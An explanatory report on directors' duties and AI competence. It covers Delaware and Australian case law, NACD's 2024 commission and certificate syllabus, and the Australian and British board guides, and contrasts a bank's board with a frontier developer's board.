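# What company directors are expected to know about AI: competency frameworks, surveys of boards, and catastrophic risk

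## What does a board do about AI, and what counts as competence?

A board of directors oversees a company's management, usually at a few meetings a year. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, several kinds of organisation have published advice on what directors should know about artificial intelligence (AI). Some are membership associations that train and advise directors, such as the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) in the United States, the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) and Britain's Institute of Directors. Others include the World Economic Forum and proxy advisers, the firms that recommend to investors how to vote at shareholder meetings. In surveys, most boards report knowing little about AI.

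Most companies buy AI, adapt it and use it in their own business, which is known as enterprise adoption. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. Their boards oversee work that could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties, extreme economic damage or loss of human control over AI. Whether the same advice can serve directors of both kinds of company depends on what a board does and how much a director has to understand to do it.

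### Overseeing and managing

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* provides that a company's affairs are managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In all but small companies, executives run the business under the board's direction. Directors choose the chief executive, approve the strategy and budget, and check on results and risks.

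Boards divide their work among committees, small groups of directors who look at one area in detail and report back to the full board. An audit committee, for example, oversees the accounts and financial controls. Some boards assign AI oversight to their audit, risk or technology committee, while others keep it with the full board.

Directors serve part-time, and Jørgensen (2026) points out in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that they have relied on management both to carry out the strategy and to decide what information the board receives. A director who knows nothing about AI can't tell whether management's reassurances about it are justified.

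### The legal floor

Directors' legal duties predate the current wave of AI but are general enough to apply to it. The most basic is the duty of care. *AI in the Boardroom* (2026), a bulletin from the Canadian law firm Fasken, gives the usual standard, which is that directors must show the care, diligence and skill of a reasonably prudent person in comparable circumstances. Courts soften this standard with the business judgment rule, which protects decisions made with proper rigour, even if they turn out badly.

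In Delaware, a breach of the duty of care rarely costs a director money. Company charters there routinely free directors from personal liability for it, as The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains, but they cannot excuse disloyalty. Lawyers focus so much on the separate duty of oversight, named after the 1996 case *Caremark*, because the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that it is part of the duty of loyalty.

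Caremark claims are hard for shareholders to win. Shareholders must show that the directors "utterly failed" (Skadden, 2019) to set up any system of reporting or controls, or that they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, shareholders must prove bad faith, so directors who tried but did poorly are not liable under Caremark.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the best-known case in which such a claim survived, followed a listeria outbreak at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. According to JD Supra, the directors allegedly had no food-safety committee, no regular process for managers to report to them on food safety, and no schedule for discussing it. The company's nominal compliance with federal food-monitoring rules did not help the directors, because it did not show that the board itself was monitoring anything. The court expected the board to try to inform itself about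 matters "intrinsically critical" to the business.

When a board has a system, the claim usually looks much weaker. On August 13, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors and officers over the door plug that blew out of one of its aircraft above Portland, Oregon, in January 2024. The shareholders had alleged dozens of red flags. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) reports that the court held that the board had robust reporting mechanisms and had exercised business judgment.

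How any of this applies to AI is still a guess. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim over a failure to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Bongiorno and colleagues expect opaque systems to make internal monitoring harder, because it can be difficult to tell why a model behaved as it did. The Caremark test is also mainly about directors' effort and has very little to do with whether they understood what they were told. A board that commissioned and sat through quarterly AI reports without understanding them would probably have a decent defence, at least until one of the reports contained a red flag.

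Australian courts have said more about what a director must personally understand. The country's companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can sue directors under section 180 of the Corporations Act for failing to act with care and diligence, without proving dishonesty. The leading example is the Federal Court of Australia's *ASIC v Healey* (2011). The directors of Centro, a property group, had approved annual accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term liabilities as long-term and omitted guarantees worth about US$1.75 billion. Justice John Middleton called the directors "intelligent, experienced and conscientious" but still found against them. He held that each director must read, understand and focus on a document of this kind before approving it.

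Middleton also said that directors need at least a "rudimentary understanding" of the company's business, and a questioning mind. They do not need "infinite knowledge or ability", and may delegate the day-to-day work. But they cannot leave a subject to the colleague who knows it best, because a director's duty to notice what ought to attract inquiry extends beyond their own expertise.

This standard is workable for accounts. The judge could call the required financial literacy "not complicated" because everyone agrees on what a current liability is, and a director either knows it or doesn't. Nobody has settled what the equivalent knowledge would be for AI.

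### ASIC v Bekier

AI entered this line of cases indirectly in March 2026, through *ASIC v Bekier*, a case about money laundering and criminal links at a casino run by Star Entertainment. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) reports that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duties, but the seven former non-executive directors (board members with no management job) had not. ASIC did not appeal. In June the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and disqualified him for six years. Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues' *ASIC v Bekier* (2026) reports that Martin was fined A$400,000 and disqualified for seven years.

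The remarks on AI arose from an argument about paperwork. The directors said that no one could reasonably expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when critical papers arrived minutes before it began. Justice Michael Lee had some sympathy with this description, but not with the defence. In a passage quoted in AICD's *AI and board reporting*, he wrote that board papers had once been a modest bundle and now resembled "an electronic publishing project". *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) notes that he relied on *Healey* for the principle that a board can control the information it receives, so it cannot plead that there was too much.

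Lee accepted that AI might help with the overload and that many directors already used it informally to prepare for meetings. But in a passage that Fasken reproduces, he urged caution about letting AI summaries replace "careful reading and interrogation" of the papers. He thought boards should adopt a formal policy on such tools instead of tolerating private use.

AI was not central to the findings against the two executives. The remarks concern directors who use AI to read their papers, and they do not settle what a director must know about the AI that the company uses or sells. Bell (2026) draws the same distinction in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*.

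The lecture by Andrew Bell, Chief Justice of New South Wales, contains the clearest list of questions the law leaves open. He asked what level of knowledge directors must have about the AI platforms their company uses, whether a merely basic knowledge would breach section 180, and whether AI literacy should be a criterion when a board assesses its skills. He declined to answer most of his questions because they might come before him in court. But he suggested that someone might argue for "a close knowledge" of the company's AI use as part of the minimum that every director owes.

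That is very different from the rudimentary understanding of the business that Middleton required, and regulators have not resolved the difference. Under ASIC's 2024 guidance, which Bell quotes, directors should be aware of how their companies use AI, how far they themselves rely on its output, and what risks are reasonably foreseeable. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, wrote in April 2026 that many boards were "still developing the technical literacy" they would need to challenge management effectively. It did not say how much literacy would be enough. Jørgensen expects the standard to rise in any case, because once AI tools let directors find out more for themselves, courts and investors may start judging them by what they could have found out.

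### Literacy, fluency and expertise

Writers of guidance have stepped into this space, with a vocabulary that needs some care.

AI literacy means understanding AI well enough to follow a discussion and ask relevant questions. AICD and Human Technology Institute's *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026) sets this as its standard, saying that directors need a "minimum viable understanding" of AI but need not be experts. A literate director would know, for instance, that developers train a model on data instead of writing a rule for every output, which makes its behaviour harder to predict than that of ordinary software.

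AI fluency, a looser term common in surveys and in course titles such as AICD's "AI Fluency for Directors Sprint", means working familiarity with AI. There is no agreed test of fluency, so two directors who both claim it may have very different knowledge of AI.

AI expertise is professional experience in building, researching or running AI systems. Outsiders usually judge it from a director's biography, which is a crude method but relies on facts they can check.

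AI literacy lets a director ask whether anyone tested a model for dangerous abilities, but it may take expertise to judge from the answer whether the test was any good.

A board can reasonably have one member who knows AI well and others who know it slightly, since Middleton wanted boards to draw on people from varied backgrounds. But on the reasoning in *Healey*, the others can't leave the subject to her and stop paying attention. They need to know enough about AI to notice when she is worried, and preferably when she is wrong. Shirley Chowdhary, a director whom AICD quotes, argues for educating the whole board together because boards "live and die as a collective". Fasken doubts that boards can generally build reliable literacy on their own, and recommends outside specialists.

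### The forms that guidance takes

A competency framework, broadly defined, is any published statement of what directors should know or be able to do about AI. The most common form is a guide that explains the technology and the board's role, often with a list of questions to put to management. The questions are easy to ask but useful only to a director who can judge the answers. Courses go further, and some end in an exam, which provides evidence that a particular person learned something.

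A skills matrix is a table that shows which of the skills the board wants each director has. Companies use it to find gaps and choose new members. A tick in the AI column may mean a career in machine learning or a two-day course, depending on who filled it in. A voting policy sets out when a proxy adviser or investor will oppose a director's election, and is the only form on this list that carries a penalty.

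The rest is voluntary, but it may still matter in court. Justice Lee cited an AICD publication on directors' use of AI and said that it "repays close reading". Guidance that the profession wrote for itself is an obvious place for a judge to look when deciding what a reasonable director would have known about AI.

### A bank and a developer

Suppose a bank's managers want to buy an AI agent to handle customers' routine queries, so that call-centre staff can take the harder ones. The AICD and Human Technology Institute guide gives this as a typical use. The managers would compare vendors and run the trial within limits set by the board.

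If a frontier developer's managers wanted to train a model more capable than any they had built, they too would do the technical work and the board would set limits, but the decisions would look quite different.

| Company | Decision for the board | Who is harmed if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Whether the agent may only give information, or may also act on accounts | Customers who receive wrong answers or lose money |
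| Bank | Which customer data the vendor may hold, and how far to depend on that vendor | Customers whose data leaks; the bank, if the service fails |
| Bank | What checks for unfair treatment must come before launch | Customers whom the system treats worse because of age, sex, race or disability |
| Bank | What happens to call-centre staff | Employees who lose jobs or hours |
| Developer | Whether to commit the money and computing power to train the model | Investors; the public, if the model has dangerous abilities that no one can yet control |
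| Developer | Which test results would stop training or release | People whom the model helps someone to attack, most of them strangers to the company |
| Developer | How heavily to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Anyone whom a thief could target with an unguarded copy |
| Developer | Whether staff may use the model internally before testing ends, and who can halt it | The company first; the public, if the model acts outside its limits |

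Most of the people the bank's AI agent could harm have some relationship with the bank. They can complain, and in Australia consumer, privacy, discrimination and employment law protects them. The bank can also switch the agent off. An AI developer's mistakes can harm people who have never heard of the company, and no board can recall model weights once they have been published or stolen.

The bank's directors may even have to defend against cyberattacks made with a model that the developer's directors had a say in whether to release. In May 2026 ASIC wrote to financial firms, in a letter quoted by Bell, that frontier models were "lowering the barrier to sophisticated cyber activity", and urged them to strengthen their defences.

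Delaware's oversight duty would probably demand more of the developer's board than of a bank's. An AI customer-service agent is one risk among many at a bank, but a frontier model is central to its developer's business, much as ice cream was to Blue Bell's, so a court would very likely treat its safety as critical. Even so, the board would owe only a good-faith effort to monitor, and only to the company and its shareholders. A third party harmed by the model could not sue under Caremark, and the injury would count in a Caremark suit only as a loss to the company.

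The bank's directors can also get a good deal of outside advice, because other banks have bought similar agents, and consultants and supervisors have seen such agents fail. The developer's directors have fewer outsiders to consult, because many of the people best able to judge whether a new model is dangerous work for the company that wants to release it.

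## What does the US directors' association ask directors to learn?

NACD says it has more than 24,000 members. Its *AI and Board Governance* (2023) aimed only to make directors "conversant in the basics" of the technology. In October 2024, NACD's Blue Ribbon Commission gave a fuller answer. The association appoints this panel of directors, investors and advisers each year to study something boards find difficult. NACD has since added an online certificate with an exam, a workshop for whole boards and more guides.

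### The 2024 commission

The commission had 24 members. Its cochairs were Nora Denzel, the lead independent director of the chipmaker AMD, and David Kenny, who chaired Nielsen and Best Buy. NACD's *Meet the 2024 Blue Ribbon Commission* (2024) lists the other members, including a principal at the fund manager Vanguard, the World Economic Forum's head of governance and trust, a Harvard Business School professor and two retired Air Force generals. Many of the rest sat on the boards of companies that use technology but don't sell it, such as Molson Coors and Sally Beauty. No member listed a job or board seat at a frontier AI developer.

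Denzel and Kenny (2024), in *Letter from the Cochairs*, wrote that the launch of ChatGPT had felt like a "Big Bang moment", but the commission covered technology in general. It offered directors a White House list of 13 technologies to guide their studies. The list includes generative AI alongside clean energy, directed energy and space technologies, so a board could follow the commission's advice by studying another technology, such as semiconductors, instead of AI.

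Kenny and Denzel, in *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*, sort the commission's ten recommendations under oversight, insight and foresight. The four on oversight say that boards should align the company's use of technology with its purpose and values, revise their committees, define their role in overseeing data, and settle which technology decisions need their approval. Kenny and Denzel point out that many boards review a project only if it costs more than a certain sum, and that trials of new technology often cost less, so a board may never hear about a risky trial.

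Under "insight," the commission asks boards to establish and evaluate directors' technology proficiency and to get better metrics from management. Under "foresight," it asks them to treat technology as a core part of long-term strategy, hold exploratory discussions with management, and make time on the agenda for both. Much of this reads like advice on growth, and several commissioners stressed that taking no technology risk was itself a risk.

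### Why there is no single standard

One commissioner said there had to be a minimum standard of technology proficiency for all directors. The commission did not write one, because businesses have different remits and use different technologies. It said each board should instead agree on what proficiency means for its own company and how directors will reach it.

That is reasonable up to a point. A hospital group's directors need to know about errors in diagnosis, and a shipping line's probably don't. But some facts about AI matter at any company that uses it. For example, a model can give different answers to the same question, or do well in a demonstration and fail in use. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a later NACD guide, mentions both facts, but as risks of buying AI and not as things every director should know. NACD could have made a short list of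 such facts and left each board to add to it.

Instead, Kenny and Denzel give five attributes for boards to consider. A proficient director:

- helps management make progress and does not impede it;
- is fluent enough to ask about the second-, third- and fourth-order effects of technology strategy and risk;
- keeps learning about technology;
- is curious about the projects that will bring the company value, soon or later;
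- notices how technology is changing the industry, including what it requires of workers and how they feel about it.

Most of these describe temperament. Only the ability to ask about knock-on effects clearly requires knowledge, and even there a confident generalist could do fairly well. The item about not impeding management is odd, because part of a director's job is to say no. The commission probably had in mind directors who block sensible projects because they don't understand them, but a board that marked its members down for getting in management's way would penalise some of its most useful directors.

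Another commissioner set a much higher standard, defining proficiency as "proven experience and capabilities" in understanding, building and creating value with technology. This is closer to expertise than to literacy, and few boards could demand it of every director. Kenny and Denzel quote both commissioners but don't choose between their views.

### How a board is to teach itself

The chair or lead director draws up a learning plan with the head of the nominating and governance committee, which handles director appointments and evaluations. They start with the trends affecting the company's industry, identify the technologies directors must be able to discuss, and plan the teaching around them. Kenny and Denzel warn against chasing every "shiny object". If an emerging technology threatens to disrupt the business, the board revises the plan.

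The plan should also account for differences in what directors already know. Those who no longer have an executive job may need to refresh their knowledge of basics such as e-commerce and infrastructure, and new directors should get a detailed introduction to the company's own technology. Directors can learn from outside experts whose knowledge the board has checked, an advisory board, managers, accredited courses and their own reading.

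The commission also wants directors and executives to attend some training together, so that they share a vocabulary and executives learn what puzzles the board. But a board that learns about AI alongside its managers may also pick up their assumptions. Sandlin and colleagues see the same danger in reporting, and warn of "circular governance", in which the people being overseen dictate the terms of their oversight.

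Kenny and Denzel say that the board should hold itself accountable to its plan. But one of their examples is a board that runs optional bimonthly webinars on emerging technology, and the directors who skip the webinars are quite likely the ones who need them. EqualAI (2026) reports that only 18% of respondents to NACD's 2025 survey had an AI education plan for directors.

### Evaluation, recruitment and the lone expert

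Once a board has defined proficiency, the commission wants it to assess individual directors, committees and the whole board against that definition. The criteria might include depth of knowledge, engagement and curiosity. Many commissioners favoured 360-degree assessments, which gather feedback on a person from the people around them. One commissioner's board hires an outside firm to run these every other year and rotates firms to prevent bias.

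For recruitment, the board should set a baseline that every candidate must meet, then look for people who fill its gaps. Kenny and Denzel compare the baseline to reading a balance sheet, which any director should be able to do. But accounting has an agreed standard, which the court relied on in *Healey*. US Securities and Exchange Commission rules also list what an audit committee's financial expert must understand, including accounting principles and internal controls. AI has no equivalent, so a board that wants one has to write its own.

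The commission's firmest advice is not to rely on one designated "technology expert" to educate everyone else as questions come up. The other directors may lean on that person too heavily, and the arrangement burdens the expert unduly. One commissioner remarked that getting someone from Silicon Valley was no solution. Before recruiting a specialist, boards should ask themselves four questions, which Kenny and Denzel adapt from NACD's handbook on cyber risk:

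- How are we defining expertise?
- Would we be handing one person a responsibility that belongs to the whole board?
- How would a single expert fit with technology work that increasingly cuts across departments?
- Would we be setting a precedent for giving every other specialism a seat?

This matches the reasoning in *Healey* and is sound advice about deference. A board may still need a specialist, either a director or an outside adviser, to check management's technical answers.

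NACD published a toolkit with the report, and the executive search firm Russell Reynolds Associates wrote the parts on assessing directors. The firm's *Director Technology Proficiency Evaluation* (2024) has boards define bands of proficiency, assess each director's level of knowledge and give them feedback. Its *Assessing Technology Governance Behaviors* (2024) covers candidates as well as sitting directors, and sorts behaviours into foundational, differentiating and emerging.

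These tools are the closest thing in NACD's material to a marking scheme. Only members can see them in full, so an investor who hears that a board has used them can't easily find out what the board measured. Search firms are paid to find directors, so they have some interest in boards discovering gaps.

### The Carnegie Mellon certificate

In December 2025, NACD (2025) announced a certificate in AI oversight with Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College. The course draws on the college's existing programme for chief data and AI officers, and the syllabus reflects this.

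NACD's *Effective AI Oversight for Directors Certificate Program* has ten online modules that total 22 hours. Directors have six months to complete them at their own pace. The program costs $3,995 for corporate members, $4,495 for individual members and $4,995 for non-members. Directors who complete every module take a final exam, and the fee covers two attempts.

| Module | What it teaches | Main subject |
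|---|---|---|
| 1. Program Overview | The structure and goals of the course | Introduction |
| 2. Enterprise Data Management Fundamentals for AI Enablement | How good data practices support AI | Data and business |
| 3. Aligning Data and AI Strategy in Digital Transformation | How AI fits into a company-wide transformation | Data and business |
| 4. Data-Driven Decision Making | How to use analytics in board decisions | Data and business |
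| 5. Demystifying AI | The basic technologies and their applications | How AI works |
| 6. Overview of Data and AI Infrastructure for Stakeholders | How to assess the systems and resources AI requires | Data and business |
| 7. Role of the Data and AI Leader | How the board oversees the leadership of data and AI | Data and business |
| 8. Responsible AI Governance | How to oversee AI with accountability, transparency and fairness | Behaviour and safety |
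| 9. Securing AI | How to ensure that AI systems are safe and reliable | Behaviour and safety |
| 10. Putting the Pieces Together | How to turn the lessons into governance practices | Review |

If the modules are equally long, each takes about 2.2 hours. Five of them, half the syllabus (11 hours), cover data management, business transformation and the people and systems behind them. Two, a fifth of the syllabus (about 4.4 hours), cover how AI systems behave and whether they are safe. Including "Demystifying AI" in the second group would raise its share to three tenths.

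These shares are rough because they rest on titles and one-line descriptions. A lecturer on infrastructure, for example, may well spend time on how systems fail. The share for safety could be too high, because NACD's announcement lists "AI system security" among the topics, and protecting a model from attackers is a different problem from learning how it behaves when no one is attacking it. None of the ten descriptions mentions catastrophic risk.

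The balance is defensible for most companies. Sandlin and colleagues argue that AI is only as valuable as the data behind it, and that projects stall when the data is poor or hard to reach. A bank's director would probably benefit more from a morning on data management than from one on how researchers test models for dangerous abilities. However, NACD oversells the result when it says that the exam demonstrates "competency mastery of AI oversight", because about three working days is too little time to master the subject.

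### Shorter courses and the whole-board workshop

NACD's *A Director's Guide to AI* is a nine-hour live online course held over three sessions. NACD rates it "Basic", requires a year's board experience but no preparation, and awards credits for attendance. NACD's 2026 catalogue, *AI Governance Education*, groups such courses into pathways for building knowledge, applying it and advancing as a leader. Certificates are in the last pathway, which is for experienced directors, so a certificate that takes 22 hours of online study is among the most advanced AI training NACD offers.

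NACD also offers a two-hour workshop for whole boards, *AI Strategy and Governance*. Its seven learning objectives include competitive strategy, ethics, disclosure and fiduciary duty. Afterwards the company receives a certificate in its own name, which it can cite in its proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before they vote.

NACD markets the workshop to boards that want to signal "credible, verifiable governance maturity" to investors, proxy advisers and regulators. But an investor can verify from the certificate only that the board completed a two-hour workshop. NACD openly says that the certificate affirms the board's collective readiness, not each director's, and that directors should also study on their own. Two hours may be a decent start for a board that has never discussed AI, but the certificate doesn't distinguish directors who understood none of the workshop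 from those who already knew the material well.

### Guides since the commission

*Implementing AI Governance*, which NACD published in September 2025, is more specific about AI than the commission was. It divides the board's work into strategy, capital allocation, risk and technology competency, and gives good signs, warning signs and things to measure for each. Staff of the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium led by chief executives that works to speed up AI deployment, helped its three named authors write it.

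Directors can easily apply some of this without technical knowledge. For example, Sandlin and colleagues suggest that a realistic target is for 15–25% of AI pilots to reach production, and that a board should worry if managers run several pilots without first defining success. They want management to map the AI tools in use and the data each can access, and they suggest monthly or even fortnightly updates where quarterly ones are too slow. They also describe a training exercise in which directors had to respond to a simulated lawsuit over discrimination by an AI system.

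The guide's discussion of risk is mainly about companies that build with other firms' AI tools. Its other warning signs follow from that, including staff who adopt tools without approval and contracts that make it hard to change vendor. Sandlin and colleagues also tell boards to be wary when managers describe AI projects in technical terms without clear business outcomes. That warning would suit a frontier developer poorly, because directors of a company that trains models sometimes need that kind of description.

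They say that every director needs "at least a foundational knowledge of AI", but don't specify what that includes. They go further than the commission on checking competence. They recommend that the nominating committee add AI to the board's skills matrix, verify directors' AI credentials and experience, and assess AI competence in regular director evaluations. Verification would fix one weakness of the skills matrix, because directors could no longer present a two-day course as equivalent to a career in AI.

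NACD's other recent publications add less. *New Guide for Corporate Boards Addresses the Rising Stakes for Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026) announced a fifth edition of the cyber handbook, with six principles and expanded guidance on emerging technologies. Larry Clinton, whose Internet Security Alliance wrote the handbook with NACD, says independent assessors have found that its practices improve security. A similar study of the AI guidance would be valuable.

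The 2024 report is still the latest from a Blue Ribbon Commission on technology. The 2025 commission's topic was trust between the board and the chief executive, according to NACD's *Meet the 2025 Blue Ribbon Commission* (2025), and the 2026 commission's topic is carrying out strategy.

### Could a board find that a director falls short?

A board could find that a director lacks proficiency in AI, but only against a standard the board had written itself. Suppose one bank decides that every director must be able to explain what its AI customer-service agent may do on its own, what failures the tests found, and who can switch it off. Another bank decides that directors should attend two webinars a year and show curiosity. Both have defined proficiency, as the commission recommends, and can use their definition in a learning plan and an annual evaluation. A director could clearly fail the first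 bank's standard but would be unlikely to fail the second's. The commission's recommendations don't require the second bank to set a higher standard.

In a 360-degree assessment, much of the evidence comes from colleagues who may know no more about AI than the director they are rating. They can say whether she reads the papers and asks questions, but they may well mistake confidence for knowledge. The Carnegie Mellon exam avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on her colleagues' opinions. A board could require everyone on the committee that oversees AI to pass it. But given the syllabus, a pass would mostly show that a director understands how companies manage data and adopt AI.

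NACD's published advice is also lenient about weak results. They lead to feedback and more education, and the board considers them when planning succession and recruitment. Kenny and Denzel set no deadline for improvement and no point at which a director should step down. This makes some sense, since a director who is poor on AI may be an excellent chair of the audit committee. It also gives a board little reason to be strict. A written finding that a director doesn't understand AI would be unpleasant to deliver to a colleague, and could be awkward if shareholders later sued and obtained it.

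## What do guides from Australia, Britain and the World Economic Forum expect?

NACD leaves each American board to decide what its directors should know about AI. The main guides from elsewhere mostly do the same, but they give more help to directors who know little. The World Economic Forum published *Empowering AI Leadership*, a toolkit for boards, in January 2020. The Institute of Directors published *AI Governance in the Boardroom*, a paper for British boards, in June 2025. AICD and the Human Technology Institute published the second version of their Australian guide in June 2026, and it is the only one of the three that has a name for the level of knowledge it expects.

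### Australia's minimum

Three researchers from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney wrote the guide with one author from AICD. They drew on the institute's research and on interviews and roundtables with directors and other specialists. The guide is for Australian boards in general and includes checklists for small businesses and charities.

The AICD and the Human Technology Institute define a director's "minimum viable understanding" of AI as enough to ask the right questions, make informed decisions about strategy, and ensure that suitable structures and processes are in place. They don't list the facts a director would need, or explain how a board could tell that a director lacked them.

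The first part of the guide is a fair substitute for a syllabus, though. A director who read its 17 or so pages would learn:

- how traditional AI, which does one defined task, differs from generative AI, which produces text or images, and from agentic AI, which plans and carries out several steps towards a goal;
- which words in a management paper may be a sign of AI, such as "model", "algorithm" or "predictive analytics";
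- that harm can come from a system that fails, from people who misuse it deliberately, or from an organisation that uses it recklessly;
- why the bills keep rising, which is largely because vendors charge by the token (a word or fragment of a word that a model reads or writes) and agents use a lot of them.

The last item is unusually practical, because Australian business leaders were complaining about the cost of AI when the guide came out, and a director who had never heard of tokens would struggle to question a budget for them.

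If directors use AI to prepare for meetings, AICD and the Human Technology Institute also want them to understand the tools' strengths and weaknesses, including the risks of bias and poor security. They want the company's register of AI systems to include any that the board uses. Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, has already built an AI agent that helps directors analyse their board papers.

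The suggested remedies for a board that thinks it lacks the skills are to train its members, recruit new ones, or set up an advisory committee of AI experts. Large companies may also want an outside expert to advise the board from time to time, but AICD and the Human Technology Institute warn against relying too much on this advice. For training, they point to a short course that AICD runs with the University of Sydney and Deloitte, and to a series of webinars.

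Many companies don't see AI as mainly the board's job. In late 2025, the institute asked 419 Australian directors, executives and other decision-makers which roles were primarily responsible for the safe, lawful and responsible operation of AI. Respondents could name more than one role; 52.9% named the chief executive and only 21.8% named the board.

### The operating model and its red flags

Most of the guide is about what a company should have in place, not what directors should know. It follows a model with four parts that the institute developed while advising organisations. For the bank that wants an AI agent to handle customers' routine queries, the model would work roughly like this:

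- Strategy: the board decides what the bank wants from AI and how much risk it will accept. It may accept less from an agent that talks to customers than from a tool that only staff use.
- Structure: the bank names an executive who answers for the agent, settles who approves risky uses, and agrees with the board on what it will hear and how often.
- Practices: managers check the agent against the law, write a policy for its use and enter it in the register. They limit what it can read or change, and keep a log of what it does.
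- Enablers: the bank makes sure its data and computer systems are good enough, trains its staff, and consults the people affected.

Each part comes with four questions for directors to ask and four red flags. The red flags are probably the most useful thing in the guide for a director with little technical knowledge, because they describe bad answers. She doesn't have to understand agents to notice that no one can name the executive responsible for one, or that the bank adopted it without first working out what could go wrong.

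But the red flags mostly catch organisational failures. If managers have named an executive, tested the agent and written up the results, the list won't help a director judge whether the tests were any good. AICD and Human Technology Institute also reasonably tell directors to expect reports without unnecessary technical language, but managers will usually decide what is unnecessary.

### How Westpac teaches its board

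The guide's main example of board education is Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks. Its chief executive and executive team meet monthly as an "Executive AI Council", which has no formal role in managing risk. Developers and product owners from across the bank demonstrate their AI projects live, without slides, and the executives ask them questions.

The board receives a quarterly update on AI and attends a series of classes alongside the executives. The classes began with culture and transformation, moved on to responsible AI, and ended with a technical grounding. The AICD and the Human Technology Institute praise the shared classes for giving both groups the same basic understanding.

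Westpac's programme has a clear advantage over a single workshop, since directors return to the subject and each class builds on the last. The order is a little odd, because the directors discussed how to use AI responsibly before anyone explained how it works. AICD and the Human Technology Institute conclude that Westpac is strengthening its ability to oversee AI. That may well be true, but they describe only the programme's design and give no evidence of what the directors learned.

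Telstra was stricter with its employees, who had to complete training on Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a module on responsible AI before they could use Copilot at work. Telstra recorded more than 18,000 completions. The AICD and the Human Technology Institute present this as good practice for staff but suggest no equivalent for directors. A board could easily adopt one, for example by requiring directors to attend a session on how AI agents fail before they vote on whether to buy any.

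### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The first version of the AICD and Human Technology Institute guide was mainly for directors of Australia's 300 largest listed companies. It was for organisations that use AI, "as distinct from developers and distributors". The second version does not include that statement, but it is still about deploying and using AI.

The 2024 guide had eight elements, compared with four parts in the new one, and it listed 56 warning signs. Directors were expected to probe further if they saw any of the 27 amber signs, and to work with management to fix the problem if they saw any of the 29 red ones. The new version has 16 red signs and no amber ones. It is easier to use in a meeting, but some good warnings have gone. One amber sign was that nobody had independently checked a vendor's claims about its product. A long-term ban on all AI was rated red because some employees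 would probably use AI on their own devices anyway.

The 2026 version also omits a passage headed "How much should directors know about AI?" According to that passage, the necessary knowledge depended on how common AI was in the company and its sector, and directors in the technology industry would probably need a higher baseline. It also advised against appointing an AI expert to the board as a substitute for developing the skills of managers and other directors. In the 2026 version, recruiting members with the right skills is simply one of the three remedies.

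It's a pity that the passage was removed. A sliding scale is vague, but it at least reflects that a director of a software company needs to know more than a director of a chain of bakeries. A single minimum for all directors will tend to be set at the level appropriate for the bakery chain.

The 2024 guide also came with a separate introduction to AI for beginners. To help directors decide which document to read, the AICD and the Human Technology Institute gave them statements to tick, such as "I am not clear how AI is different to other technologies". This self-assessment was crude, but it made directors think about what they didn't know.

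The advice on how to organise AI oversight has also changed. The 2024 guidance argued that existing systems for managing IT risk were "largely unsuited" to AI. The 2026 guidance says that many organisations will handle AI risks through their existing frameworks, and that a dedicated body may not be necessary.

Telstra's experience probably explains some of this. In 2024 its Risk Council for AI and Data, a group of specialists from across the company, reviewed every proposed use of AI that might have more than a low impact on people. Employees called the process "absolutely essential". By 2026 Telstra had redesigned the council because it overlapped with existing checks on privacy and security and there were doubts that it could cope with the growing number of proposals. Its successor looks only at risks specific to AI.

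Most of the new material is about agents, costs and returns. The AICD and the Human Technology Institute now devote one of the guide's three parts to whether AI pays for itself. They advise boards to judge one use at a time, and to check how many of the intended users have adopted it, how well it performs, and whether the improvement extends to the wider business.

### Britain's 80 questions

A panel of experts, several of whom run consultancies, wrote the Institute of Directors (IoD) paper with Erin Young, the IoD's head of innovation and technology policy. The paper is for boards of any size, in any sector and at any stage of adopting AI. Its 12 principles come from a framework that one panel member, Pauline Norstrom, published through her own consultancy in February 2020. The IoD first adapted them in 2023 and revised them for the 2025 edition.

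The Institute of Directors lists, under each principle, questions that boards should consider. The table gives each principle in shortened form, with a paraphrase of one of its questions.

| Principle | One of the questions for the board |
|---|---|
| 1. Monitor regulation and politics | Have we worked out which British and EU rules apply to us? |
| 2. Keep auditing the AI in use | Do we have an up-to-date inventory that includes AI inside suppliers' tools? |
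| 3. Assess impacts and risks | Can people affected by an AI-assisted decision understand how we reached it? |
| 4. Establish board accountability | Does the board have the capability and confidence to evaluate AI's risks and opportunities? |
| 5. Set high-level goals | Have we defined what success or failure would look like? |
| 6. Empower an independent review committee | Does the committee have the power to veto or delay a project? |
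| 7. Check and document data | Do we know where our data came from, and whether any of it is synthetic? |
| 8. Train people | Do frontline staff have the time and tools to challenge what an AI system produces? |
| 9. Protect privacy | Are we sure our AI systems don't process more personal data than they need? |
| 10. Build in security | Have we hired people to try to break into our AI systems, and what did we learn? |
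| 11. Test systems and remove harmful ones | Do we have a clear process for pausing a system that causes harm after launch? |
| 12. Review regularly | Is each system still doing what we said it was for? |

The IoD lists about 80 questions under the principles, and more in side panels. At five minutes each, the 80 would take a board more than six and a half hours. The IoD doesn't say which matter most, so a board with only half an hour has to choose for itself, and one that knows little about AI may choose badly.

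Only one of the 80, under the fourth principle, is directly about the directors' own ability. The IoD sets no minimum level of knowledge, and the principle on training is mainly about staff. The IoD does tell boards to treat the answer "We're not sure" as the start of proper oversight, because ignorance is "never a safe position".

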